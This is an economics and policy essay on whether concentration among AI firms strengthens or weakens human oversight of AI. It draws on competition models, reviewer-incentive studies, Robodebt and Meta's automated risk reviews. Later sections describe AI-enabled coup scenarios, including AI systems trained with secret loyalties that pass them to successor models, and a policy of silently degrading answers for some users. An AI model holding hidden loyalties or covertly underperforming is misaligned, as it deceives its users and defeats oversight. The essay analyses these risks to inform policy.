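So far we have assumed that only one firm saves money by removing human oversight. In practice, an AI developer sells its system to every firm that will pay, and any of them can stop requiring human approval of what the system does. The first to do so gains only until the others follow, and then the whole saving goes to the firms' customers.

A competing firm therefore gains nothing lasting by dropping approval, while a secure monopolist would go on gaining 275 a year. By that measure, competing firms have the weakest reason to remove human oversight, but they may remove it anyway, because a firm that kept it when others did not would lose money on every unit. If that firm closed, its owners might lose little, since they were earning only an ordinary return, but its managers would lose their jobs. Griffith and Van Reenen mention models in which managers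 work harder to cut costs when competition makes bankruptcy more likely.

The pressure to remove human approval also depends on how the developer charges. Arrow describes an inventor who licenses a new method to a competitive industry and sets the royalty at the full saving, so the producers earn nothing extra before or after adopting it. A sole AI developer that could charge separately for use without human approval would set that charge just below 10 a unit. Its customers' costs would then be about 50 with or without approval, so a firm that kept its approvers could survive. If several developers competed, the charge would fall towards zero, the price of the service would fall towards 40, and firms with approvers would have to leave the market.

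Here, unusually, concentration among AI developers relieves the pressure on their customers to remove human oversight, because the developer overcharges them. This happens only if the developer can tell supervised use from unattended use. If the same licence covers both, the customer keeps the saving of 10 and has the usual reason to drop human approval. The developer would also earn 500 a year from unattended use and nothing from supervised use, so it would have a strong reason to persuade customers that they do not need the checks.

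### Level firms and laggards

By 2000, most formal theories predicted that competition would reduce innovation, while most of the newer data suggested the opposite. Aghion, Bloom and colleagues (2005), in *Competition and Innovation*, built a model in which both can happen. Innovation rises as competition increases from a low level, then falls as competition increases further, so the graph is an inverted U.

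Each industry in the model has two firms that make the same product, and buyers' total spending on it is fixed at 1. Every innovation cuts a firm's unit cost by the same proportion. The firms are either level, which Aghion and colleagues call "neck-and-neck", or one step apart. If the leader innovates again, the laggard automatically learns the leader's previous method, so the gap stays at one step. The leader never innovates because it would gain nothing by doing so.

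The leader earns a profit *L* and the laggard earns nothing. Level firms earn *E* each, and *E* depends on how well they collude. If they collude fully, each earns half of *L*, and if they fight a price war, neither earns anything. The model always has two firms, so more competition means a lower *E* rather than more firms.

A firm that innovates at rate *n* pays *n*²/2 for research. A laggard can also catch up without paying, by copying, at rate *h*. If firms value future profit as much as present profit, each level firm chooses the *n* that satisfies

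*n*²/2 + *hn* = *L* − *E*

The right-hand side is the extra profit from pulling ahead. Competition reduces the profits of firms that are level with each other but not those of a leader, so it increases this extra profit and level firms innovate faster. Aghion and colleagues call this the escape-competition effect. The copying rate appears on the left because a lead is worth less if the other firm will soon catch up.

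A laggard innovates at the rate

*m* = √(*h*² + *n*² + 2*L*) − *h* − *n*

which falls as *n* rises. The best a laggard can achieve with one innovation is to draw level. If level firms fight a price war, drawing level brings no profit, only the chance of pulling ahead later, so the laggard makes less effort. Aghion and colleagues name this discouragement the Schumpeterian effect.

Competition also changes how many industries are level. Two level firms become unequal at the rate 2*n*, since either may pull ahead, and an unequal pair becomes level at the rate *m* + *h*. In the long run the two flows balance, so the share of unequal industries is 2*n*/(2*n* + *m* + *h*). When competition is weak, more industries are level, and in these more competition spurs both firms to innovate. As competition increases, level firms separate sooner and laggards catch up later, so more industries consist of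 a leader that has stopped innovating and a laggard that has little reason to innovate. This shift can turn the curve downwards.

Suppose that each innovation cuts costs by a quarter, which makes *L* 0.25, and that *h* is 0.2. The formulas then give these rates of innovation:

| Behaviour of level firms | Profit of each level firm | Rate for each level firm | Rate for a laggard, without copying | Share of industries that are unequal | Average rate per industry |
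|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full collusion | 0.125 | 0.34 | 0.27 | 59% | 0.555 |
| Some collusion | 0.075 | 0.42 | 0.22 | 67% | 0.566 |
| Price war | 0 | 0.53 | 0.17 | 74% | 0.554 |

The average rises and then falls, but only by about 2%. Other values of *L* and *h* can produce a curve that only rises or only falls, and when there is a hump, the average changes by at most about 10%. But moving from full collusion to a price war raises a level firm's rate of innovation by 58% and lowers a laggard's by 36%. Whether a firm has close rivals therefore matters far more in this model than where the economy is on the curve.

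### British patents and later tests

Aghion and colleagues tested the model on 311 firms listed on the London Stock Exchange, in 17 industries, from 1973 to 1994. They measured innovation by the average number of American patents an industry's firms took out each year, giving more weight to patents that later patents cited often. They measured competition, *c*, as 1 minus the industry's average profit margin after allowing for the cost of capital, so a value of 1 means that firms sell at cost.

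Across 354 yearly observations of these industries, and after allowing for lasting differences between industries and for changes common to all of them, they estimated that

log(expected patents) = 387.46*c* − 204.55*c*² + a constant for each industry and year

This curve peaks at *c* = 387.46/(2 × 204.55), or about 0.947, which is a profit margin of about 5%. On the same curve, an industry with a margin of 10% has 36% fewer patents than one at the peak, and an industry with a margin of 1% has 31% fewer. The median industry was almost exactly at the peak.

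Successful innovation can raise a firm's margin, so a correlation between competition and innovation would not show that competition was the cause. Aghion and colleagues therefore used changes in competition caused by government policy: the privatisations under Margaret Thatcher, the European single market, and remedies imposed by the British monopolies authority. The curve hardly changed. When they measured innovation by research spending instead of patents, they found the same shape in a much smaller sample, but it was not statistically significant.

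The data also supported the model's predictions that firms in more competitive industries would differ more in productivity and that the curve would be steeper in industries whose firms were technologically close. In an earlier working paper, Aghion and colleagues wrote that firms may innovate more under pressure from debt, especially where competition is weak. A dominant firm that borrowed heavily to reach its position may therefore face pressure to cut costs that doesn't come from rivals.

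The main limitation of the data for studying dominance is their range. Average margins in these industries ran from under 1% to 13%, while the monopolist in the worked market, which sells a product for 75 that costs it 50, has a margin of 33%. The "low competition" end of the British curve therefore represents moderately profitable industries rather than monopolies. Predicting a dominant firm's behaviour from the curve means extending it well beyond what Aghion and colleagues observed.

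Griffith and Van Reenen describe mixed results from other countries. Studies supported the inverted U in South Africa, Switzerland, the Netherlands and France, but work on Sweden and Japan raised doubts about it. Hashmi (2013) found that more competition went with less innovation in American data. His model let leaders get more than one step ahead, and he showed that innovation can then rise with competition, fall or do both, depending on how close the firms are. Beneito, Rochina-Barrachina and Sanchis (2017) found that competition increased innovation in Spain, and suggested that laggards innovate to avoid bankruptcy.

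Correa (2012) questioned the original estimates. He found a break in the data in 1982, when the United States set up a specialised appeals court that hears patent cases. More competition was associated with more innovation before that year but had no clear relation to it afterwards. Correa argued that the inverted U came from ignoring this break.

More recently, Cavenaile, Celik and Tian (2023), in *Are Markups Too High?*, did find the inverted U in American data, both between industries and among firms of different relative size within an industry. In their model, fitted to the American economy, economic growth fell by about a fifth when small firms competed as strongly as they did before the mid-1990s, because large firms expected lower profits and innovated less. If large firms treated the removal of human approval like other innovations, weaker competition from small firms would lead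 them to remove it sooner.

Griffith and Van Reenen conclude that the inverted U has "held up reasonably well", but that the relation between competition and innovation is on average more positive than negative. Griffith co-wrote the 2005 paper, so the review is not independent, though it reports the contrary findings plainly. The average relation modestly supports the idea that concentration slows the removal of human oversight, but the relation varies between countries and periods, which is a good reason not to base a merger policy on it.

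### From patents to human approval

The model gives a reason to worry that mergers creating two equal firms could weaken human oversight, because they can increase the pressure to cut costs even though they reduce the number of firms. Griffith and Van Reenen note that the laggard in the model can stand for a group of firms. Suppose a leader has several weak rivals, which merge into one firm that matches it. In the price-war row of the table, the industry goes from having one discouraged laggard, innovating at a rate of 0.17, to having two level firms, each innovating at 0.53.

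If the leader bought its strongest rival instead, its lead might grow and the pressure on it might fall. The two mergers could leave the market equally concentrated. Polborn's race model is a separate reason to avoid ending up with two competitors.

The model does not show that a leader would keep human approval. Its leaders stop innovating because laggards automatically learn their previous methods, an assumption that makes the mathematics manageable. Arrow's argument is a better reason to expect a leader to be careful, but it requires a position that nobody can take away. We can check the historical record to see whether any AI developer has had such a lead.

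The falling half of the curve also gives little reason to think that intense competition would protect human oversight. Laggards in the model give up on research because it costs money now and the reward is small and distant. Dropping human approval can save money immediately, so even a firm with no hope of catching the leader has reason to do it, just as the Spanish study suggests that laggards innovate to escape bankruptcy. Intense competition may therefore discourage weak firms from doing research without discouraging them from removing human checks. Where removing people takes years of investment, it is more like research, and competition should discourage it more.

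The prediction reverses if the innovation is better oversight. Suppose a law requires human approval in the example market, and a new tool cuts the cost of approval from 10 a unit to 2. A competing firm that alone had the tool would gain 8 on each of 50 units, or 400 a year. A secure monopolist's profit would rise from 625 to 841, a gain of only 216. By Arrow's reasoning, competition then gives firms the stronger motive to make human approval cheaper, because the law prevents them from saving money by abandoning it.

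Buyers might also pay more for a service that people have checked. Human approval would then make the service a better product, and Arrow's ranking need not apply to new products. *Product Innovation Incentives* compares a monopolist that would sell both the old product and the new one with an innovator that would compete with the old product's seller. In its main model, the monopolist has more reason than the innovator to introduce the new product if it is of higher quality than the old one, and less reason if it is of lower quality. A monopolist might therefore be quicker to offer a checked service at a premium, provided that buyers could tell it from an unchecked one, which they cannot do in the worked market.

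## Why dominant organisations may remove oversight anyway

If competition is only one source of the pressure to remove human oversight, a dominant organisation still faces the others. In the worked example, the monopolist gains 275 a year by dropping human approval, and its owners would want that money even if it had no rivals. Finance ministries want savings from departments that have never had a competitor. Managers may want to launch products sooner or spend less time reading AI output.

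### How far a monopolist automates

*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) models an industry in which competition leads firms to replace more workers with AI than is good even for the firms. The model is about jobs, not oversight, but it shows how much restraint to expect from a monopolist when automation saves it money.

Each of *N* identical firms chooses what share of its tasks to give to AI. Each task saves *s*, which is the wage minus the cost of the AI. The easiest tasks come first, and *k* measures how fast the cost of integrating the next one rises. Laid-off workers also buy less. If *w* is the wage, workers spend a fraction λ of their income on the industry's products, and those who lose their jobs recover a fraction η of their pay from new work or benefits, then each automated task costs the industry

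*l* = λ(1 − η)*w*

in sales. The firm that automated the task bears only 1/*N* of that loss, because the lost sales are spread over all the firms. It stops when the cost of integrating one more task equals *s* − *l*/*N*, so it automates the share

(*s* − *l*/*N*)/*k*

of its tasks, or none or all of them if the formula gives a number below 0 or above 1. A monopolist bears the whole loss of sales and therefore automates less.

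Suppose the wage is 1, λ is 0.5, η is 0.30 and *k* is 1. Then *l* is 0.35, and the formula gives these shares of automated tasks:

| Number of firms | AI costs 0.70 per task | AI costs 0.30 per task | AI is free |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 35% | 65% |
| 2 | 12.5% | 52.5% | 82.5% |
| 5 | 23% | 63% | 93% |
| Very many | 30% | 70% | 100% |

The monopolist automates least in every column, and automates nothing when the saving is smaller than the lost sales. Concentration therefore restrains automation in this model, but less so as the technology improves. If *k* falls from 1 to 0.5 while AI costs 0.30, the monopolist automates 70% of its tasks, as much as a crowded industry does when *k* is 1. If *k* falls to 0.35 or less, it automates all of them.

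The monopolist limits automation only because its workers are also its customers. The assumption that they spend half their income on one industry's products is generous. If they spend 5%, *l* is 0.035 and the monopolist automates 66.5% of tasks, barely less than the 70% in a crowded market. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas point out that layoffs in one industry reduce spending in all the others. A firm that monopolises one industry is still only one of many employers, and most of the sales lost through its layoffs are other firms' sales.

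Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas nonetheless expect the problem to be worst in fragmented industries that use the most capable AI, not among dominant technology companies. This supports the case for concentration. Their prediction is theoretical, and they say the effect may remain too small to detect if displaced workers find new jobs quickly enough. Of the six policies they compare, only a tax on each automated task fully corrects the problem.

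The argument about jobs applies only partly to human oversight. A firm could lay off half its staff and still have people approve what the AI does, or keep everyone and let the AI act without approval. If it lays off the approvers, their wages are probably too small a part of its customers' spending to deter even a monopolist. In both cases, though, a monopolist limits a harm only as far as the harm reduces its own profit, which is also why the lone developer in Choi and colleagues' model can release too early.

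### Better AI makes checking more expensive

*The Human-AI Contracting Paradox*, a 2025 working paper by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School, describes another source of pressure. An employer usually cannot see how carefully a reviewer reads, so it has to reward correct results. But when the AI is nearly always right, a reviewer who approves everything without reading it gets nearly the same results as a careful one.

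Suppose careful reading takes effort that the reviewer values at €1 an item, and it catches every error. If the AI gets 10% of items wrong, reading raises the chance of a correct result by 10 percentage points, so the reviewer will read carefully only if the bonus is at least €10 per correct item. If the AI gets 1% wrong, the bonus must be at least €100, even though the reading takes the same effort.

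The benefit of checking falls at the same time. With a 10% error rate, an employer that would otherwise pay no bonus gains from this scheme only if an uncaught error costs it more than €100. With a 1% error rate, that threshold rises to €10,000. If the employer could observe the reading and pay €1 for it, the thresholds would be €10 and €100. So when an uncaught error costs between €100 and €10,000, the better AI leads the employer to give up checks that are worth the effort.

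Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* that this is a general problem. If pay is proportional to the number of correct results, the bill grows at least in proportion to 1/*p*, where *p* is the AI's error rate. Checking only a random sample and paying for the correct results in it does not change this. Non-proportional schemes, such as a bonus for reaching a target, may slow the growth, but the bill still rises without limit as *p* approaches zero if pay depends only on whether the results are correct.

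*When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's summary of Bastani and Cachon's work, describes three ways an employer might respond. It can limit or delay its use of AI, rely on the AI alone and accept occasional failures, or choose a less reliable system that keeps people alert. An employer without rivals faces the same choice. It can more easily afford the €100 bonus, but it also keeps more profit if it doesn't pay.

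Reviewers also need skill, and practice gets scarcer as the AI improves. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* raised this worry in general terms, and *The Institutional Window* (2026) puts a formula to it. In the model, people learn from the AI's failures on cases they work on themselves, and forget on cases they leave to the machine. To keep their skill constant they must work on a share

γ/(φπ + γ)

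of all cases, where π is the AI's failure rate, φ is the speed of learning and γ is the speed of forgetting. If people learn ten times as fast as they forget, they need half of all cases when the AI fails 10% of the time, and 91% when it fails 1% of the time. For radiology, *The Institutional Window* puts the requirement at more than nine scans in ten, read without decisive help from the machine. A hospital that did this would give up most of the labour it bought the AI to save. The requirement is lower if checking a correct answer also teaches something, but it still rises with reliability unless such a check teaches as much as diagnosing a failure.

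An organisation might also drop its reviewers because they do not improve the results. Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better* reports a study by Alex Moehring and collaborators of hundreds of radiologists. Those who had an AI tool did about as well on average as those without it, although the AI alone outperformed roughly three quarters of the radiologists. Given results like these, the only hospital in a region could remove the radiologist from routine scans to benefit its patients.

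Bastani and Cachon's problem has a remedy, at least in theory. Yin and colleagues propose planting errors in the AI's output and paying reviewers for each one they catch. If one item in 20 has a planted error and each catch earns €20, a careful reviewer earns an average of €1 an item, however reliable the AI is. The employer pays about €1 an item instead of €100. It must know the right answers to the planted items, and the planted errors must look natural enough that reviewers can't tell them from the AI's own. An organisation that takes this trouble can therefore afford to oversee very reliable AI, so it is important to know what managers do when nobody is pressing them.

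### What sheltered managers do with slack

The economist John Hicks suggested in 1935 that the best of all monopoly profits is a quiet life. A manager who wants one might keep the people who approve an AI system's actions because dismissing them is unpleasant. *Enjoying the Quiet Life?* (Bertrand and Mullainathan, 2003) provides some evidence from American manufacturing that managers prefer a quiet life, although the managers it covers were sheltered from takeovers, not from competitors.

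A hostile takeover lets a buyer acquire a badly run company against its managers' wishes and replace them. Between 1985 and 1991, 30 American states passed laws that made such takeovers much harder to finance. Each law covered the companies incorporated in that state, wherever their factories were. Bertrand and Mullainathan could therefore compare two factories in New York, one owned by a company incorporated in Delaware and the other by one incorporated in California, before and after Delaware passed its law in 1988. Both factories faced the same local economy, but only the Delaware company's managers were newly protected. The full data contained about 224,000 yearly observations of factories from 1976 to 1995.

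After the laws passed, wages in the protected companies rose by about 1% for production workers and about 4% for office workers. Companies typically closed or sold about 9% of their factories each year, and protection lowered that rate by around 2 percentage points. It also lowered the rate at which they opened or bought factories, typically about 6.5% a year, by 1 to 2 points. The companies did not grow or shrink, but their productivity and profitability fell.

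Bertrand and Mullainathan conclude that the average manager prefers to avoid difficult decisions, and wants neither to build an empire nor to maximise profit. They found growth only in head offices and other administrative offices, where staff became more numerous and better paid. Employment in these offices rose by roughly 8 to 11%, depending on the statistical controls, though the lower estimate narrowly misses the usual threshold for significance.

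These results partly support the hope that a dominant firm would keep its human checks. Sheltered managers paid their staff more, kept old factories open and employed more people in offices, so they would probably also be slow to lay off reviewers. But they were also slow to start difficult projects, and rebuilding a company around AI agents is difficult.

But it is easier to keep employing reviewers than to keep their reviews effective. Someone has to plant test errors, rotate staff, make them practise without the AI and act on what they find, and a manager who wants a quiet life has good reason to neglect this work. A sheltered organisation could easily keep the same number of approvers but have them approve everything. Bertrand and Mullainathan's data do not measure how carefully anyone worked, though the fall in productivity does not suggest greater effort.

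The study also weakens the argument that dominance gives managers slack. The protected managers behaved differently even though their companies sold into the same markets as before, so owners and potential buyers must have been putting pressure on them until then. Demanding shareholders put the same pressure on a monopolist.

### Governments with no competitor

Only the government pays Australia's welfare benefits, so recipients cannot switch to another provider. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme examined what happened when the government automated the recovery of supposed overpayments. The Department of Human Services developed the scheme, and the Minister for Social Services proposed it as a budget measure in 2015.

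According to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview by Australia's financial regulator, APRA, the scheme went back as far as the 2010–11 financial year and relied heavily on "income averaging". Averaging spreads a person's yearly income evenly over the year. Suppose someone earned A$26,000 in six months of work, then lost the job and correctly claimed benefits for the other six months. Averaging assigns A$1,000 to each of the 26 fortnights, including the 13 in which the person earned nothing, so the benefits look like overpayments.

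Before the scheme, a compliance officer would look into such a mismatch and could ask the employer when the person had worked. The scheme largely removed that step and left recipients to prove that they owed nothing. iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body* recounts that the commission described the automation as extremely rigid, a set of business rules that could not depart from predefined actions. The scheme shows why an organisation might want to do without the officer, although it did not use AI in the modern sense.

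The department raised debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. The commission found the scheme "neither fair nor legal", and was struck by how rushed it had been and by how far public servants would go "to oblige ministers on a quest for savings". IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* reports that the commission also found dishonesty and collusion to hide the scheme's lack of a legal basis. Heavy public criticism had begun by the end of 2016, but the government kept the scheme going until November 2019.

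Competition for votes may have contributed to Robodebt, since a promise to save money may win some, but a government would face that competition however concentrated its markets were. The lack of a competing provider also made the errors harder to escape. A bank that invented debts for its customers would lose many of them within weeks, whereas Robodebt's targets had to wait for journalists, courts and eventually a commission.

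In the Dutch childcare benefits affair, officials remained in the process but failed to protect parents. The Dutch tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud, often demanded that they repay the whole benefit, and drove many into serious debt. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021. From 2013 the authority had used a self-learning model to score applications for the risk of error or fraud, and officials reviewed those with high scores. Amnesty International reported in 2021 that these officials received no information about why the model had given an application a high score, so they had no way to judge whether the score was right.

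No competitor forced the tax authority to hurry or to hide the model's reasons. But it was under strong political pressure to crack down on benefit fraud, and officials who expect fraud may see little need for a check that protects the accused. Compared with Robodebt, the affair therefore had less to do with saving on staff and more to do with an organisation that did not want to be slowed down.

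Both cases are famous because they went badly, so they cannot show how often governments remove effective oversight. Other monopolies may have kept good checks without attracting attention. Studies that compare safeguards across many organisations are better evidence of how common removal is. But the two cases do show that an organisation can remove human checks or make them ineffective on a very large scale, even when it has no commercial rival.

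### Meta's risk reviews

Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, is an example from business, though a less clear one. For years, employees assessed whether each new feature might violate users' privacy, harm children or spread dangerous content, and they had to approve updates before users received them. *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy* (Allyn and Bond, 2025) reported from internal documents that the company would soon automate up to 90% of these assessments.

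Under the new process, a product team fills in a questionnaire and usually receives an "instant decision" that lists the risks and what the team must do about them. The team itself then confirms that it has done this. The team also decides whether to ask for a human review, which is still available for projects that involve new risks or on which the team wants advice. Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, told Allyn and Bond that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts and have little incentive to prioritise privacy. Meta judges product teams partly on how quickly they launch, so the people who now decide whether to involve a human reviewer are those who lose most from the delay.

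Meta replied that it was automating only low-risk decisions, still used human expertise for "novel and complex issues", and audited the automated decisions. The documents showed that Meta was also considering automation in sensitive areas, including AI safety and risks to young people. Meta's Rob Sherman denied that AI was making risk decisions at all, in *Meta's risk assessment updates look toward holistic approach* from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. He said the company had looked for parts of its decisions that people could write down in advance for a system to apply.

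Both accounts can be true. People at Meta would write the rules and audit the results, but in most cases nobody outside the product team would look at a feature before its launch. In the terms used in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, Meta was moving its reviewers from in the loop to over the loop. In October 2025 it also cut jobs in its risk organisation. Meta's chief privacy officer told staff in a memo, published by Business Insider, that automated reviews had reduced the number of people the company needed.

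Meta still faced rivals when it made this change. Allyn and Bond name growing competition from TikTok, OpenAI and Snap as one reason for it, along with a new emphasis on unrestrained speech and the wish to update apps faster. Meta had billions of users and says it had invested billions of dollars in privacy, so it could afford human reviewers, but its managers felt they had to move faster. As Schumpeter would have expected, a large share of the current market did not make them feel safe from a newcomer with a different product.

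### Whether size makes an organisation easier to hold to its checks

Defenders of concentration can reply that a large organisation has more reputation to lose and is easier to regulate. Arrow's replacement effect gives the reputational argument some theoretical support, since it means that a fixed loss of reputation can deter a secure monopolist from dropping approval when it would not deter a competing firm. One former Meta employee called faster risk assessment "almost self-defeating" because each of the company's launches attracts so much scrutiny, which regularly finds problems.

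Scrutiny changes an organisation's behaviour only if somebody can act on it. A monopolist's unhappy customers can't switch to a competitor, so they have to persuade a regulator, a court or a parliament to act for them. Robodebt, the Australian government's automated welfare debt scheme, continued for about three years after it came under heavy criticism.

Size also has a practical advantage that the argument usually leaves out. Yin and colleagues suggest basing planted errors on real AI mistakes that people have corrected. An organisation that handles millions of cases has many of these, while a small firm with a reliable AI may have almost none. The larger organisation can also spread the cost of testing with planted errors over far more decisions. A dominant organisation could therefore run better oversight than small competitors at a lower cost per decision, if its managers wanted to or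 the law required it.

After reaching an agreement with Meta in 2012, the US Federal Trade Commission began to supervise how the company handled personal information. Current and former employees say this made privacy reviews of its products compulsory. A regulator could hardly supervise a thousand small social networks so closely. Yet the requirement to hold reviews did not stop Meta from making automated review the default.

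Users in the European Union may keep more protection. According to the internal documents, Meta's headquarters in Ireland would continue to oversee decisions about products and data in the EU, where the law requires large platforms to police themselves more strictly. If European users do keep more human review, the reason is the law rather than Meta's dominance, because Meta has the same owners and managers, and much the same rivals, in Europe and the United States.

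## Concentrated control and the loss of influence by everyone else

Even if a dominant organisation keeps skilled people checking its AI and they do the job well, they work for that organisation and check the AI against its instructions. People outside may have no say in those instructions. The case for dominance is that it keeps humans in charge, but those humans could be a few dozen employees who answer to one board or one minister.

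### Oversight by a few and influence for the many

Human oversight of AI does not determine whether people at large are disempowered, meaning that they lose influence over the economy, the state and their own future. If a town voted to let an AI run its traffic lights without anyone approving each change, its residents would keep their influence as long as they could vote to switch the system off. A secret police force could exercise strong human oversight by having officers carefully approve every arrest that an AI proposes, but the people arrested would have no influence.

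Governing Transformative AI's *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* defines power, following the sociologist Max Weber, as the probability that someone can carry out his own will "despite resistance". By this definition, the monopolist in the worked example has the same power over its buyers whether or not it keeps human approval.

*The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) describes concentrated power as most harmful when people cannot understand a decision, negotiate its conditions, switch providers or obtain a review. Parents in the Dutch childcare benefits affair could not switch to another tax authority, and even the officials who reviewed their applications could not see why the model had selected them.

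*Extreme power concentration*, a problem profile by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes how people could lose influence while staying in office. In its invented scenario, the US government merges all American AI development under a council of officials and company executives. By 2032, AI companies provide most federal tax revenue. When the president proposes blocking a merger between two of them, the council's AI-generated forecasts predict economic collapse, and the proposal fails. People still hold every important office, but they depend on advice from systems that quietly favour one company. The scenario is not evidence that this will happen, but it shows that people at the top could keep control while almost everyone else loses it.

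### What a single project would no longer need

The most careful comparison of one developer with several is *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?*, a 2024 Forethought research note by Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, updated in 2025. They accept part of the case for dominance: they expect that merging all Western AGI projects would reduce racing between them. But they conclude, very tentatively, that a merger would probably do more harm than good, because it would concentrate power in three ways.

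A single project would have fewer outsiders able to expose malpractice. Experts at a rival company can recognise a false claim about an AI system, and their employer gains customers if they reveal it. After a merger, those experts would work with the people they might have exposed.

A company with close rivals has to offer better AI to more people for less money, or lose customers. A sole project wouldn't face that pressure, so it could keep its most capable system for its own use and sell an older one. Everyone else would then have worse access to advanced AI. Hadshar and Davidson consider this a serious loss of power in itself, because they expect future systems to let people do far more than today's chatbots do.

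The last change is a closer tie between the project and one government. The US president has limited time, so if there are fewer projects, each can get more attention. The project would gain resources unrelated to AI, and the project and the government would become less independent of each other.

These predictions concern a project that does not exist, but AI systems that states already use provide some related evidence. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) compares several of these systems by how much control the executive has over each one and how many data sources the system connects. The most centralised were IJOP, a policing platform in the Chinese region of Xinjiang, and Sfera, the facial recognition system in the Moscow metro. Fewer institutions had the power to veto or limit the centralised systems, and Sfera is exempt from any legal oversight of biometric systems in Russia.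 The comparison covers only a handful of surveillance and military systems, and centralisation need not be the cause of the weaker oversight, since authoritarian governments may centralise because they already lack checks.

The most fragmented system in the comparison was the network of number-plate cameras run by Flock Safety, a private American company. The company operates the cameras as separate deployments, so no single decision can end the system. Having many centres of control can therefore make a harmful system harder to remove, as well as harder for one person to abuse.

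In theory, competition pushes a developer to sell to customers but also gives it a reason to withhold its best work from would-be rivals. Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, recounts criticism of Anthropic for a policy that could silently worsen some of its AI's answers when users appeared to be training competing systems. Konwinski co-founded the software company Databricks and has an interest in open access, but the incident fits the theory.

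### Seizing power with fewer helpers

Large undertakings have always needed many people to agree to take part. 80,000 Hours points out that the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak and that Amazon needs 1.5 million. A coup needs soldiers who obey and officials who keep the state running, and any of them may refuse. If AI systems can do this work, a small group needs far fewer people to agree.

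*AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) examines how such a group could seize power. Two of the dangers it identifies, secret loyalties and exclusive access, depend on the number of developers.

An AI system with a secret loyalty appears to serve its users but works for a hidden person or group. In a scenario 80,000 Hours describes, someone at a leading developer trains the loyalty into one system, which helps build the next generation and passes the loyalty on. Governments and armies eventually deploy these later systems, and the group then uses them to take over. Outsiders with weaker AI might never find the loyalty, and Hadshar and Davidson note that a single project would leave fewer independent experts to look for it.

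A group with exclusive access to an AI system can use capabilities that nobody else has, for example to hack military systems or plan a campaign of persuasion, even if the system has no hidden loyalty to the group. A single project could keep such a system to itself at no commercial cost, because it has no competitor to keep up with.

Other routes to a coup don't require a dominant developer. An army might openly train its AI systems to obey the head of state instead of the law. 80,000 Hours suggests that military competition could make this more likely by rushing deployment, and Hadshar and Davidson agree that racing leaves less time to guard against coups. Removing rivals would therefore reduce the risk that comes from racing but increase the risk of a coup that relies on a dominant developer, and nobody has measured either effect.

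Mature democracies almost never have coups, but this is only partly reassuring because plotters have so far needed human soldiers.

A group that seized power in this way might also lose control of its own AI. In the LessWrong discussion of *AI-enabled coups*, one commenter argues that plotters would have to trust their AI systems to take over and could not easily also use people to control those systems. Each added overseer could refuse to help or warn somebody. In this extreme case, concentration of power works against human oversight, even oversight by a few.

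A milder version of this concern doesn't require anyone to plot. *The main impact from automated AI production concentration*, another LessWrong post, argues that if AI takes over AI research, fewer people will take part, leaving fewer potential whistleblowers and less scrutiny inside the company. This would happen with ten developers as well as with one, but ten developers could still watch one another.

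### A state that can do without its citizens

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al.) goes further, arguing that people can lose influence even if nobody seizes power. It argues that states serve their citizens partly because they need them to work, pay taxes, staff offices and fight. This gives even an autocrat a reason to educate people and keep their cooperation. When AI can do this work, that reason weakens, even if elections continue.

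Suppose taxes on people's work provide 80% of a government's revenue. A school programme that costs 5% of revenue and makes people 10% more productive raises revenue by about 8%, so it pays for itself. If taxes on AI companies come to provide 95% of revenue and taxes on people's work only 5%, the same programme raises revenue by 0.5%. A government that cares about its citizens may still fund it, but one that cares only about revenue will not.

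Kulveit and colleagues compare this with "rentier states", which rely on income such as oil revenue. These governments can be less responsive to most citizens because they need little from them and can buy the loyalty of the elites and the army. The comparison would still need to be checked against the historical record.

Retired people in rich democracies do little paid work and no military service, yet governments spend heavily on them, in large part because they vote. Revenue therefore cannot be the only reason governments provide for their citizens. If votes alone can protect people who contribute little, they might protect everyone after automation.

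Kulveit and colleagues' argument about force answers this better than their argument about taxes. An election removes a government only if the police and the army act on the result, and pensioners' votes have so far counted in countries where those forces were willing to respect them. At present, a ruler can't mistreat the population too badly, because soldiers and police officers come from it and can refuse orders or stand aside while others overthrow him. Automated forces would remove both restraints, and AI surveillance might let the state stop protests before they grew.

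Sharing the profits of AI would not necessarily preserve people's influence. Kulveit and colleagues argue that if most people lived on state payments, they would lose their economic leverage over the state while the state gained leverage over them. People could be richer than they are today but have less influence. They would also have good reason not to oppose whoever could stop their payments.

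This argument is mainly against replacing people, and it would apply even if a thousand AI companies did the replacing. But concentration also changes whom the government depends on. A government that raised its revenue from a thousand companies could lose any one of them without much harm. If three companies provided most of its revenue, each could demand favours by threatening to cut back. If the state owned the only project, it would depend on almost nobody.

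*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) reasonably holds that concentration alone does not establish that people will lose their influence permanently, and that anyone who predicts this has to explain how the influence of a few becomes harmful and why the available means of correction fail. Replacing human soldiers with machines would explain why correction fails, but only once machines can do nearly all of an army's work. Until then, people could still reverse the weakening of their influence that the argument describes.

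In an interview with Qureshi, Hadshar gives a reason to worry sooner. She doubts that checks and balances, which developed over centuries to suit people working at human speed, will work for much faster AI workforces. A court that takes a year to rule on a decision may be of little use if AI systems have already acted on that decision thousands of times.

### Whether rules can do the work of rivals

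Defenders of a single project can reply that its designers could build in the missing checks. Hadshar and Davidson discuss several ways to do this. The project could let many companies adapt its models and compete to sell them. It could publish what its systems can do and how dangerous they are. The law could limit its ties to the government and forbid it to lobby politicians or invest in the media. In the narrowest design, the project would only train and safety-test the basic models, and would then have to share models nearly as good as its best with private companies.

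They answer that such checks would be "a matter of policy, not competitive survival", and therefore easier to reverse. They ask what would stop a project with enormous power from ignoring the checks, and say they have seen no plan that comes close to being robust enough.

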